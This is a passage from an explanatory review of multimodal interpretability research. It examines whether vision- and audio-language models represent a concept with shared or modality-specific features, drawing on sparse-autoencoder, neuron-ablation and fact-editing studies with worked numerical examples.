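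The proof depends on the assumption that a picture and its caption share the same z. Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and pictures have properties that no caption mentions, such as how someone cropped them. Lee and colleagues also prove that any gap between a picture and its caption means that at least one concept has different directions in the two modalities, but this follows only if the model has no separate features for modality itself. The embeddings of the dog picture and the word "dog" can be described in either of two ways:

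| Description | Dog picture | The word "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| One dog direction, plus a modality direction | 0.8 × dog + 0.6 × modality | 0.8 × dog − 0.6 × modality |
| Two dog directions | 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 × (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |

Both descriptions are exact. The second uses one active feature per input instead of two, which SAE training favours, as in absorption.

The measured distances probably reflect more than such a constant difference, because the SAEs in the experiments had bias terms that could absorb it. But the SAEs' feature directions are estimates. An image feature for baseball may include part of the direction for grass, and a text feature may include part of the direction for "game", which would make the two features differ even if the model had a single direction for baseball. The correlation of 0.67 is also consistent with the features representing somewhat different things.

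### How much of the split the SAE creates

If the SAE's objective produces part of the split, a different objective should find more shared features in the same embeddings. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, consider matched image and text embeddings that are similar but that an SAE can reconstruct using separate features for each modality. They prove that a larger set of features can reconstruct these embeddings equally well, with every matched pair sharing at least one feature.

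Their construction works on the baseball directions. Part of ψ lies along φ, and the rest lies along some direction r at right angles to it, so ψ = 0.58φ + 0.81r. The caption can therefore use the image feature for baseball together with a feature for the remainder:

| Features available | Active for the picture | Active for the caption | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | φ at 1 | ψ at 1 | None |
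| One halfway between them | The shared feature at 0.89 | The shared feature at 0.89 | 21% of each |
| φ and r | φ at 1 | φ at 0.58 and r at 0.81 | None |

The last row gives perfect reconstruction and a shared feature, but the caption needs two active features instead of one. Lee and colleagues' proof allows only one active feature at a time, which excludes this solution. In practice, an SAE with a fixed number of active features could use it only by dropping a feature it would have used for something else. The theorem also permits one new feature for every matched pair, possibly millions, so it proves that a shared description is possible but not that a useful one exists.

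Kaushik and colleagues then trained SAEs to use the same features for a picture and its caption. For each feature, they added a penalty of √(a² + b²), where a is the feature's strength on the picture and b is its strength on the caption. If the picture and caption each activate one feature at strength 1, the total penalty is √2, or about 1.41, when it is the same feature and 1 + 1 = 2 when the features differ. Their full method also masked the same random features for both the picture and its caption during training, so that both had to be represented with the same remaining features.

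These are the numbers of features that were active for at least one of 10,000 images, at least one of the matching texts, or both:

| Model and training data | Method | Images only | Texts only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Standard | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Full method | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| CLIP, COCO | Standard | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
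| CLIP, COCO | Full method | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |

Even the standard SAE for CLIP had 5,364 of 8,192 features active for both images and text. This can be consistent with Papadimitriou and colleagues' results, because a feature counts as active for both even if it is active for thousands of pictures and only one caption. Its modality score could still be close to 1. Most features can therefore be active for both modalities while nearly all of the activity is in one.

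Sharing also made the features more useful across modalities. Kaushik and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing the SAE feature strengths for each picture with those for each class name. With CLIP, accuracy rose from 30.3 per cent for the standard SAE to 37.3 per cent with sharing. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 65.7 to 84.2 per cent. CLIP's own embeddings reached 68.6 and 91.6 per cent on the two datasets, so the features still lacked much of the information that connects pictures with words.

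### What sharing costs

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on CLIP, using the same total number of SAE parameters for each. One was Kaushik and colleagues' penalty. Another, from *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), rewards an SAE for giving a picture and its caption similar feature strengths. Lee and colleagues' own method trains separate SAEs for images and texts, then pairs the features whose strengths correlate most and gives both features in a pair the same index.

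| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | A correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, Dhimoïla and colleagues' reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, Kaushik and colleagues' penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unpaired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

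Kaushik and colleagues' penalty gave the best ImageNet accuracy but raised the reconstruction error by about 17 per cent. Pairing separate features gave nearly the same accuracy without raising the error, and was much better at finding captions. Pairing only renumbers the features and leaves their directions unchanged. Good performance with paired or shared features therefore shows that picture features have counterparts for text, but not that the model uses one direction for a concept in both modalities.

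Lee and colleagues' theory predicts that an SAE trained with Dhimoïla and colleagues' reward keeps separate image and text features for a concept until the weight on the reward passes 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the cosine between the concept's image and text directions. For baseball, ρ is 0.58, so the threshold is 2 × 0.42/1.58 = 0.53. Above this weight, the SAE merges the two directions into one feature halfway between them and loses 21 per cent of each embedding's squared length. If the cosine were 0.9, the SAE would merge them at a weight of 0.11 and lose only 5 per cent. In simulations with known directions, a single SAE did better than separate ones when the image and text directions were identical, and worse when they were close but different.

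Dhimoïla and colleagues found a smaller drawback and a larger benefit. They first made artificial data in which they knew which features the two modalities shared. When shared features had identical directions in both modalities, a standard SAE scored 0.29 out of 1 for matching their pattern of use, while an SAE with the reward scored 0.52. When the directions differed, both SAEs scored about 0.82, so the reward did not seem to create false shared features. These results support the idea that a standard SAE can split a concept that the model keeps whole, although a score of 0.52 is far from full recovery.

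They then trained both kinds of SAE on a million embeddings from each of six real models. To find out what made matched pictures and captions similar, they divided the contribution from features active for both modalities by the contribution from features active for only one:

| Model | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, with reward | Ratio, standard | Ratio, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
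| CLIP, smaller version | 85.9% | 83.7% | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller version | 75.4% | 74.2% | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| SigLIP2 | 88.4% | 88.5% | 0.71 | 1.48 |

With the reward, shared features contributed more than single-modality features in all six models. In four of the six, including OpenCLIP, this was also true with the standard SAE. The reward made reconstruction only slightly worse, partly because Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest reward weight that kept the loss of explained variance below 5 percentage points.

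These results are hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' test, in which the same reward slightly lowered performance. The type of SAE may explain some of the difference. Dhimoïla and colleagues used one that chooses features in sequence, subtracting each from the embedding before looking for the next. It can therefore remove a strong modality feature first and then find "dog" in what remains. The SAEs that Lee and colleagues used choose all their features at once from the original embedding. If this explanation is right, how split a concept appears between images and text depends on the method for finding features as well as on the model.

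Results from two other methods support the same conclusion. *SPARC* (2025) makes an SAE activate the same features for all versions of an input, across different models and modalities. For each feature, the labels of the things that activated it in each version had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.26 when features were selected separately for each version. Some of that increase follows directly from the constraint. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) avoids this problem because its penalty applies only to images. The penalty encourages an SAE to use the same features throughout a connected region of a picture, such as a park bench, and different features for other regions.

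They applied it inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input and writes answers. At layer 5, the share of features with matching explanations for images and text rose by 4.3 per cent, and explained variance stayed above 99 per cent. The gain is small, and other AI models judged whether the explanations matched. But the penalty did not reward agreement with text, so cleaner image features were enough to make some concepts look less divided between images and text.

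The split is therefore probably partly real and partly an artefact of the SAE. The same concept seems to have somewhat different directions for images and text, and a standard SAE turns that difference into two separate features.

### Removing the single-modality features

Most of these results describe when features are active and what directions they have, but don't show whether the model depends on them. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by removing every feature active only for images or only for text, then checking whether the model could still match images with their captions.

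In the dog example, this would mean deleting the modality column. The dog picture's similarity to "dog" would rise from 0.28 to 0.64, and its similarity to "cat" from −0.36 to 0. The gap would disappear, but "dog" would still score 0.64 higher than "cat". Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that removing modality information preserves rankings whenever that information is at right angles to the shared information.

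In the real models, removing the features that seemed to belong to one modality nearly closed the gap between pictures and captions. An older method, which shifts the two averages together, left them in visibly different regions. With the reward, recall changed by about 0.02 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of the six models. It fell by 0.125 for the smaller version of CLIP, so some of the removed features must have helped to connect the two modalities. With the standard SAE, recall for that model fell by 0.224.

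The strongest of the removed features behaved like constant markers of modality, and others tracked things such as badly cropped pictures or patterns of names in text. A model mostly does not need these features to match pictures with captions. But Dhimoïla and colleagues removed them all at once and tested retrieval in general, so their result does not show whether removing the features a model uses for dogs in captions would also stop it from recognising a dog in a photograph.

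## Whether ablating a concept in one modality impairs it in another

If a model uses the same features for dogs in photographs and in text, damage to one ability should carry over to the other. To test this, we can find the features that matter for dogs using only pictures, remove them, and then ask about dogs using only text. Different arrangements of features predict different results:

| Arrangement | Pictures of dogs | Text about dogs | Hammers, in pictures or text |
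|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Fails | Fails | Correct |
| Separate features | Fails | Correct | Correct |
| A mixture | Fails | Weaker, and may fail | Correct |

A mixture of shared and modality-specific features is the hardest case to recognise. Suppose the answer "dog" scores 10 points from either a picture or the word, with 6 from shared features and 4 from features that serve only that modality. Removing all the features for dog pictures leaves 0 points for a picture and 4 for the word. The model still gets the text question right if the next-best answer scores 3, as if the features were separate, but gets it wrong if that answer scores 5, as if they were all shared. Researchers therefore need to measure scores as well as answers, and to repeat the experiment by removing the features found from text.

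### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

The idea that one unit might represent a thing in several forms came from brain research. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a 2005 study in which Quiroga and colleagues found a neuron in the human hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar units in CLIP. The best known responds to a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls it a "Spider-Man" neuron.

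The Spider-Man neuron, however, is in CLIP's image encoder, so the word "spider" reaches it as pixels. It responds to two kinds of picture but has only one input modality. CLIP processes typed text in a separate encoder, so removing the neuron can't change how that encoder handles the typed word "spider".

Models such as LLaVA make it possible to test whether ablating a concept in one modality impairs it in another, because their language model processes pictures and words in the same layers. An image encoder first processes the picture, and a connector converts the result into a form the language model can use. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in the language model that help turn what a picture shows into words. They multiplied each neuron's activation by how strongly its output favours a particular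 word. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 towards "dog" contributes 1.2 to that word's score. However, a high contribution might mean only that the neuron helps to produce the word "dog", not that it helps to recognise dogs.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified LLaVA's neurons by their activity. For each neuron, they took the 50 of 23,000 image-text pairs that activated it most and checked whether it was highly active on parts of the picture, on words or on both. One neuron responded to doughnuts in a photograph and to the word for them in its description. But the model processed the description together with the photograph, so some of the activity on the word could have come from the picture. A stricter test would present the two separately.

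### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in a shared space in their middle layers, whatever the language or modality. If the hypothesis is right and the model relies on this space, removing a concept from it should impair the model's use of that concept in every modality.

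Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs and their captions through the models LLaVA and Chameleon. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between each photograph's activation and its caption's. They then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs, because unrelated inputs can also have very similar activations. If matched pairs average 0.80 and mismatched pairs 0.75, only the 0.05 difference can come from shared meaning.

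Matched photographs and captions had more similar representations than mismatched ones. The same was true of 1,000 sound clips and their labels, such as "duck quacking", in SALMONN, an audio-language model. English sentences and their Chinese translations also showed this pattern, most clearly in the middle layers. LLaVA and Chameleon, unlike CLIP, had no training objective that directly rewarded similar representations for a picture and its caption.

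Wu and colleagues also compared activations in intermediate layers with the vectors the model uses to choose its output words, a method called the logit lens. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the colour's name was the closest word in its vocabulary for more than 20 per cent of image patches at some layers. When the language model Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its activations in many later layers were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word.

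They then used English words to change how models processed other kinds of input:

| Input | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | Add the difference between "Good" and "Bad", in either direction | Shifted the sentiment of the continuation about as well as words in the text's own language |
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Shift the last number down by one | Up to 90% or more became sums such as "4=1+2+1" |
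| Python code | Add "start" minus "end" | Up to 67% of number ranges gained an explicit starting value |
| A picture with two colours | Replace one colour's activations with the word for a third colour, minus the old one | The model named the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80% of cases at the best layer |
| Animal sounds | Add the name of a non-mammal and subtract the mammal's name | The model became less likely to say that the animal was a mammal |

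In some of these tests, the model did more than repeat the word the researchers had inserted. In the sums, it added "+1" to make up for the smaller number, and in the pictures, it still named the unchanged colour correctly.

The results suggest that a signal derived from English can have the right effect on how the model processes a picture or a sound. But as with other successful edits, the model might not normally depend on that signal. Removing the shared features would test whether it does.

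### Sounds and their descriptions

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, ran an ablation of this kind on three models that take sound and text. The models had four tasks: identifying animal sounds, a speaker's emotion, a speaker's gender and the language spoken. The researchers found neurons for individual concepts, such as an angry voice.

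1. Play the model clips of angry voices, each with a question about the speaker's emotion, and average each feed-forward neuron's activation over the audio.

2. In separate runs, give the model descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry", and average each neuron's activation over the text.

3. For audio and text separately, subtract the neuron's average for the other emotions.

4. Rank all the neurons by this score, once for audio and once for text, and keep those near the top of both lists. Lin and colleagues call these cross-modal concept neurons.

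The third step removes neurons that are active for everything, because these neurons can obscure an alignment in measures of overall similarity. When Lin and colleagues compared whole activations, a match between sound and description accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in cosine similarity. Most of the rest came from labels that resembled every label in the other modality. When they compared the lists of top neurons instead, matching accounted for between 9 and 92 per cent, depending on the model and task.

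The lists for matching sounds and descriptions shared far more neurons than chance would produce, but they were not nearly identical. For emotion in one model, the overlap averaged 0.121, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This means that only about 22 per cent of the top neurons for distinguishing emotions in one modality were also among the top neurons in the other.

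Lin and colleagues then set a task's cross-modal neurons to zero, combining the neurons for all of its labels. They repeated this with longer and longer lists and recorded how many neurons they had removed when accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent of its original value and stayed down. The first number in each cell is for the task itself and the second is for the other three tasks:

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
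|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the task whose neurons were removed failed first. One fragile task can't explain this, because in two of the models every task failed first when it lost its own neurons. For emotion, removing random neurons caused a decline only when far more were removed. But Lin and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the other three tasks, so some of the damage to those tasks may have started earlier than the table suggests. If the three started out equally accurate, one could lose almost 30 per cent of its accuracy before the average fell by 10 per cent.

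The result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 is also doubtful. When Lin and colleagues resampled the test questions, the gender task failed first in only 39 per cent of the samples, compared with more than 90 per cent for each of the other nine.

Both exceptions are in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Besides the sound, this model receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. The transcript is in the language spoken, so the model may be able to identify the language without its audio neurons. This doesn't explain the result for animal sounds, which almost never have a transcript. DeSTA2.5-Audio also differs from the other two models in its language model, which its developers did not train further on audio. Lin and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. Each step at least doubled the length of the lists, so tasks with equal numbers could still have failed at slightly different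 lengths.

Because the questions were multiple-choice, the ablation might have stopped the models from understanding the written option "angry" rather than from recognising an angry voice. Lin and colleagues checked this for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni by setting the neurons to zero only while the model processed the audio, and the loss was still selective. They also found largely the same neurons when they used synonyms in the descriptions, such as "furious" for "angry", so the neurons don't just respond to one word.

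They also removed the same number of neurons chosen only for how well they distinguished the sounds. This did about as much damage as removing the cross-modal neurons, although between 37 and 74 per cent of the cross-modal neurons were less specific to audio than any neuron in the audio-only set. A neuron can therefore be important for recognising sounds without being among the most specific to them, if it is also specific to the matching text. But the comparison isn't evidence that cross-modal neurons matter more than audio-only ones, and the models may rely on both.

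These ablations test only half of the prediction, because the questions afterwards were about sounds. To test the other half, researchers would need to ask the ablated model text questions about anger, such as whether a character who slams a door and shouts is angry. Lin and colleagues also removed the neurons for all the labels in a task together, so we can't tell whether a model could lose "dog" and keep "cat".

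### Editing facts in one modality

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, tested both modalities, but they changed facts instead of removing them. They asked three models about the same people and things in three ways:

- In text alone, with the name.
- With a picture and no name, using a phrase such as "the person in the image".
- With both a picture and the name.

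For each, they used the same contribution score as Pan and colleagues to find the neurons that contributed most to the answer.

In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for text and the top 50 for pictures had an overlap of only 0.018, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap between pictures alone and pictures with names was about 0.93. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text and pictures was higher, about 0.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that these models store knowledge of the same thing in separate, modality-specific pathways.

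Questions with both a picture and a name activated nearly the same neurons as questions with only a picture. The neurons important for text questions may therefore differ from those important for picture questions because of the picture itself, not because of how the model identifies the person. Fu and colleagues could test this by adding an irrelevant picture to a text question. If the important neurons then changed from the text set to the picture set, the split would have little to do with knowledge of the person.

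They then edited the output weights of one set of neurons so that the model would give a new answer. In LLaVA, these were the percentages of questions that got exactly the new answer:

| Neurons edited | Text-only questions | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| Picture | 63.9% | 88.5% |
| Text, then picture | 94.5% | 91.1% |

Editing the picture neurons changed almost as many text answers as editing the text neurons did, which is hard to reconcile with two fully separate pathways. Editing the text neurons had much less effect on questions with pictures, and we would need the unedited model's score to know how much of the 25.8 per cent came from the edit.

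The low overlap and the large transfer can both be true, because a neuron outside the top 50 may still contribute. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a question with a picture and 2 for the same question in text. It might rank among the top neurons for the picture but not for the text. If an edit adds 1 point to the new answer's score for each unit of activation, the new answer gains 5 points with the picture and 2 in text. If the new answer was 1.5 points behind the original answer in both cases, the edit changes both answers.

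An older neuron-editing method, FiNE, also transferred well in LLaVA. The edited model gave the new answer to 97.0 per cent of questions with pictures and 92.7 per cent of text questions. The gap was larger in InstructBLIP, which gave it to 86.5 and 68.3 per cent respectively. The amount of sharing may therefore depend on the model, so results from one model can't be assumed to hold for all of them.

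Attempts to make models forget facts give similar results. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training models to forget using pictures with text worked when researchers tested them with both, but some of the knowledge remained when they tested them with text alone. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier methods for pruning neurons also forgot too little in text. We would expect these results if models have a mixture of shared and separate features. But results from methods that retrain the model are only indirect evidence about features.

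Lin and colleagues looked for neurons common to both modalities and found that recognising sounds depended on them. Fu and colleagues counted how many of the top neurons were common to both and found few. Both results are possible in one model, despite their apparent disagreement, if a minority of its neurons are shared and its performance depends on them. The studies also concerned different kinds of knowledge, since recognising anger in a voice is a simpler task than recalling a fact about a particular person.

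### Where the damage is

Even if all of a model's features for dogs are shared, an ablation can impair only pictures if it happens before the picture reaches those features:

| Place of the ablation | Possible effect on pictures | Possible effect on text |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Impaired | None, because text does not pass through it |
| Connector to the language model | Impaired | None, for the same reason |
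| Shared layers of the language model | Impaired | Impaired |

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, damaged different parts of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. After damage to the image encoder or the connector, the models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions no longer matched the pictures. After damage to the most important neurons in the language model, the models could not produce meaningful text, even when the input was only text.

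Neither result shows whether the models share features between modalities. Damage to the image encoder leaves text processing intact regardless of how the language model represents dogs, because text doesn't pass through the encoder. For the same reason, suppressing the face units in Topo-Omni's image-processing part can't show whether the model uses the same features for faces in text. Damage to the language model impaired both modalities, but the model lost all meaningful output, so we can't infer that pictures and text share features for any particular concept.

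In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a language model trained for mathematics with a related model that also takes images, and looked for neurons that both used for multi-step reasoning. Of the 6,312 neurons important in at least one model, 4,703 were important in both. Removing the shared neurons from models that take images reduced accuracy on visual mathematics problems to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons did much less damage.

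Cui and colleagues had selected neurons whose removal substantially changed the model's output on every example. Such neurons could be necessary for answering any question, not just mathematics problems. A score of zero also suggests a general failure, because some of the problems were multiple-choice, and a model that could still answer would sometimes guess correctly. To show that the shared neurons are specific to reasoning, Cui and colleagues would need evidence that the damaged model could still describe a simple picture or answer an easy question in text.

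The test is best run in the layers that both modalities share, with an ablation small enough to spare other concepts. The result can still depend on which shared layer is ablated. A model might have separate features for dogs in pictures and dogs in text in its early shared layers, then combine them in later ones. Removing the picture features from an early layer would impair the concept only in pictures, while removing the combined features from a later layer would impair it in both pictures and text.

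### Losing access and losing the concept

When a model fails on pictures of dogs after an ablation, it may have lost the ability to retrieve information about dogs from a picture, or it may have lost the information itself. In human patients, optic aphasia resembles the first case, while J.B.R.'s trouble with living things affected more than one input channel.

A failure in both modalities doesn't always mean that the concept has gone, because the ablation may have removed only the model's ability to produce the word "dog". These questions would help to separate the three explanations:

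| Question | Lost access from pictures | Lost the concept | Lost the ability to produce "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is in this picture of a dog? | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Which pet barks? | Correct | Fails | Fails |
| Does the animal in this picture bark? | Fails | Fails | Correct |
| Does a dog bark? | Correct | Fails | Correct |

The last two questions need a yes or no, so the model could get half of them right by guessing. Researchers would need many such questions, with equal numbers of each answer, and the same questions about cats and hammers to check whether the damage is specific to dogs.

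Loss of access can also be selective for a category, as happened when Farah and McClelland cut the connections from names to visual features in their network. So an ablation that impairs a model's performance on animals only in text doesn't prove that the model has separate features for them.

Partial damage to a shared feature can also look like lost access. Suppose pictures of dogs activate a shared dog feature at strength 8, the word "dog" activates it at 5, and the model needs at least 3 to answer correctly. If an ablation halves the feature's activation, pictures give 4 and the word gives 2.5. The model then fails on text but succeeds on pictures, even though both modalities use the damaged feature.

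To check whether ablating a feature impairs only text, researchers could blur pictures of the concept until they activate the feature in the intact model only as strongly as the word does. If the ablated model also fails on the blurred pictures, the loss is not confined to text. If it still recognises them, the ablation probably damaged something that only text depends on.
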